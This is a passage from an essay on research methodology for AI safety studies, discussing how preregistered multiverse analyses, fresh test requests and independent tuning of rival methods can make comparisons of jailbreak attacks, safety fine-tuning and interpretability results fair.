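The alternatives also have loopholes. In a multiverse analysis, a team can leave out the options on which its method loses, unless it has registered the list. Neutral authors may not care which method wins but still want a clear winner, and they can get one by choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores. Fresh test items are no longer fresh once the team has looked at the results and changed something. Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to be most useful where researchers can't easily obtain new data, because where they can, later tests will probably reveal the overfitting.

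For attacks, a good combination is to register a multiverse analysis and run it on fresh requests. For each attack, the team reports results for all 60 combinations of benchmark, judge and template from the earlier example, along with the average it named in advance. Reporting every combination prevents the team from picking a favourable one, and using fresh requests means it can't have developed the attack on them. Four attacks need 16,000 responses per model, or $160 at one cent each, plus the cost of judging. Writing the requests may cost more, since 800 requests take 200 hours if each takes 15 minutes to write and check. The team still needs someone else to set up the rival attacks, because neither the plan nor the new requests would reveal if the team had set them up badly.

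A full multiverse analysis requires too many training runs to be practical for most comparisons of safety fine-tuning. Comparing Keel and DPO takes 50 runs with one base model and one set of training data, and would take 450 with three of each. The team can instead vary only the judges and benchmarks, which requires no further training, and have an independent colleague tune DPO, as in the Keel protocol.

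In interpretability research, a multiverse analysis such as Mahale's can show which choices change the explanation, and so which ones a later protocol needs to specify in advance.

Registered reports are worth the delay when the experiments are expensive and the conclusion will stay relevant for longer than the review takes. A comparison of training methods that developers might use for years could qualify, but a ranking of attacks on this month's models would not. If a journal or conference doesn't offer the format, a team can still ask the inventors of the rival methods to criticise the protocol before registering it. They know how to tune their own methods and have an incentive to point out an unfair set-up.
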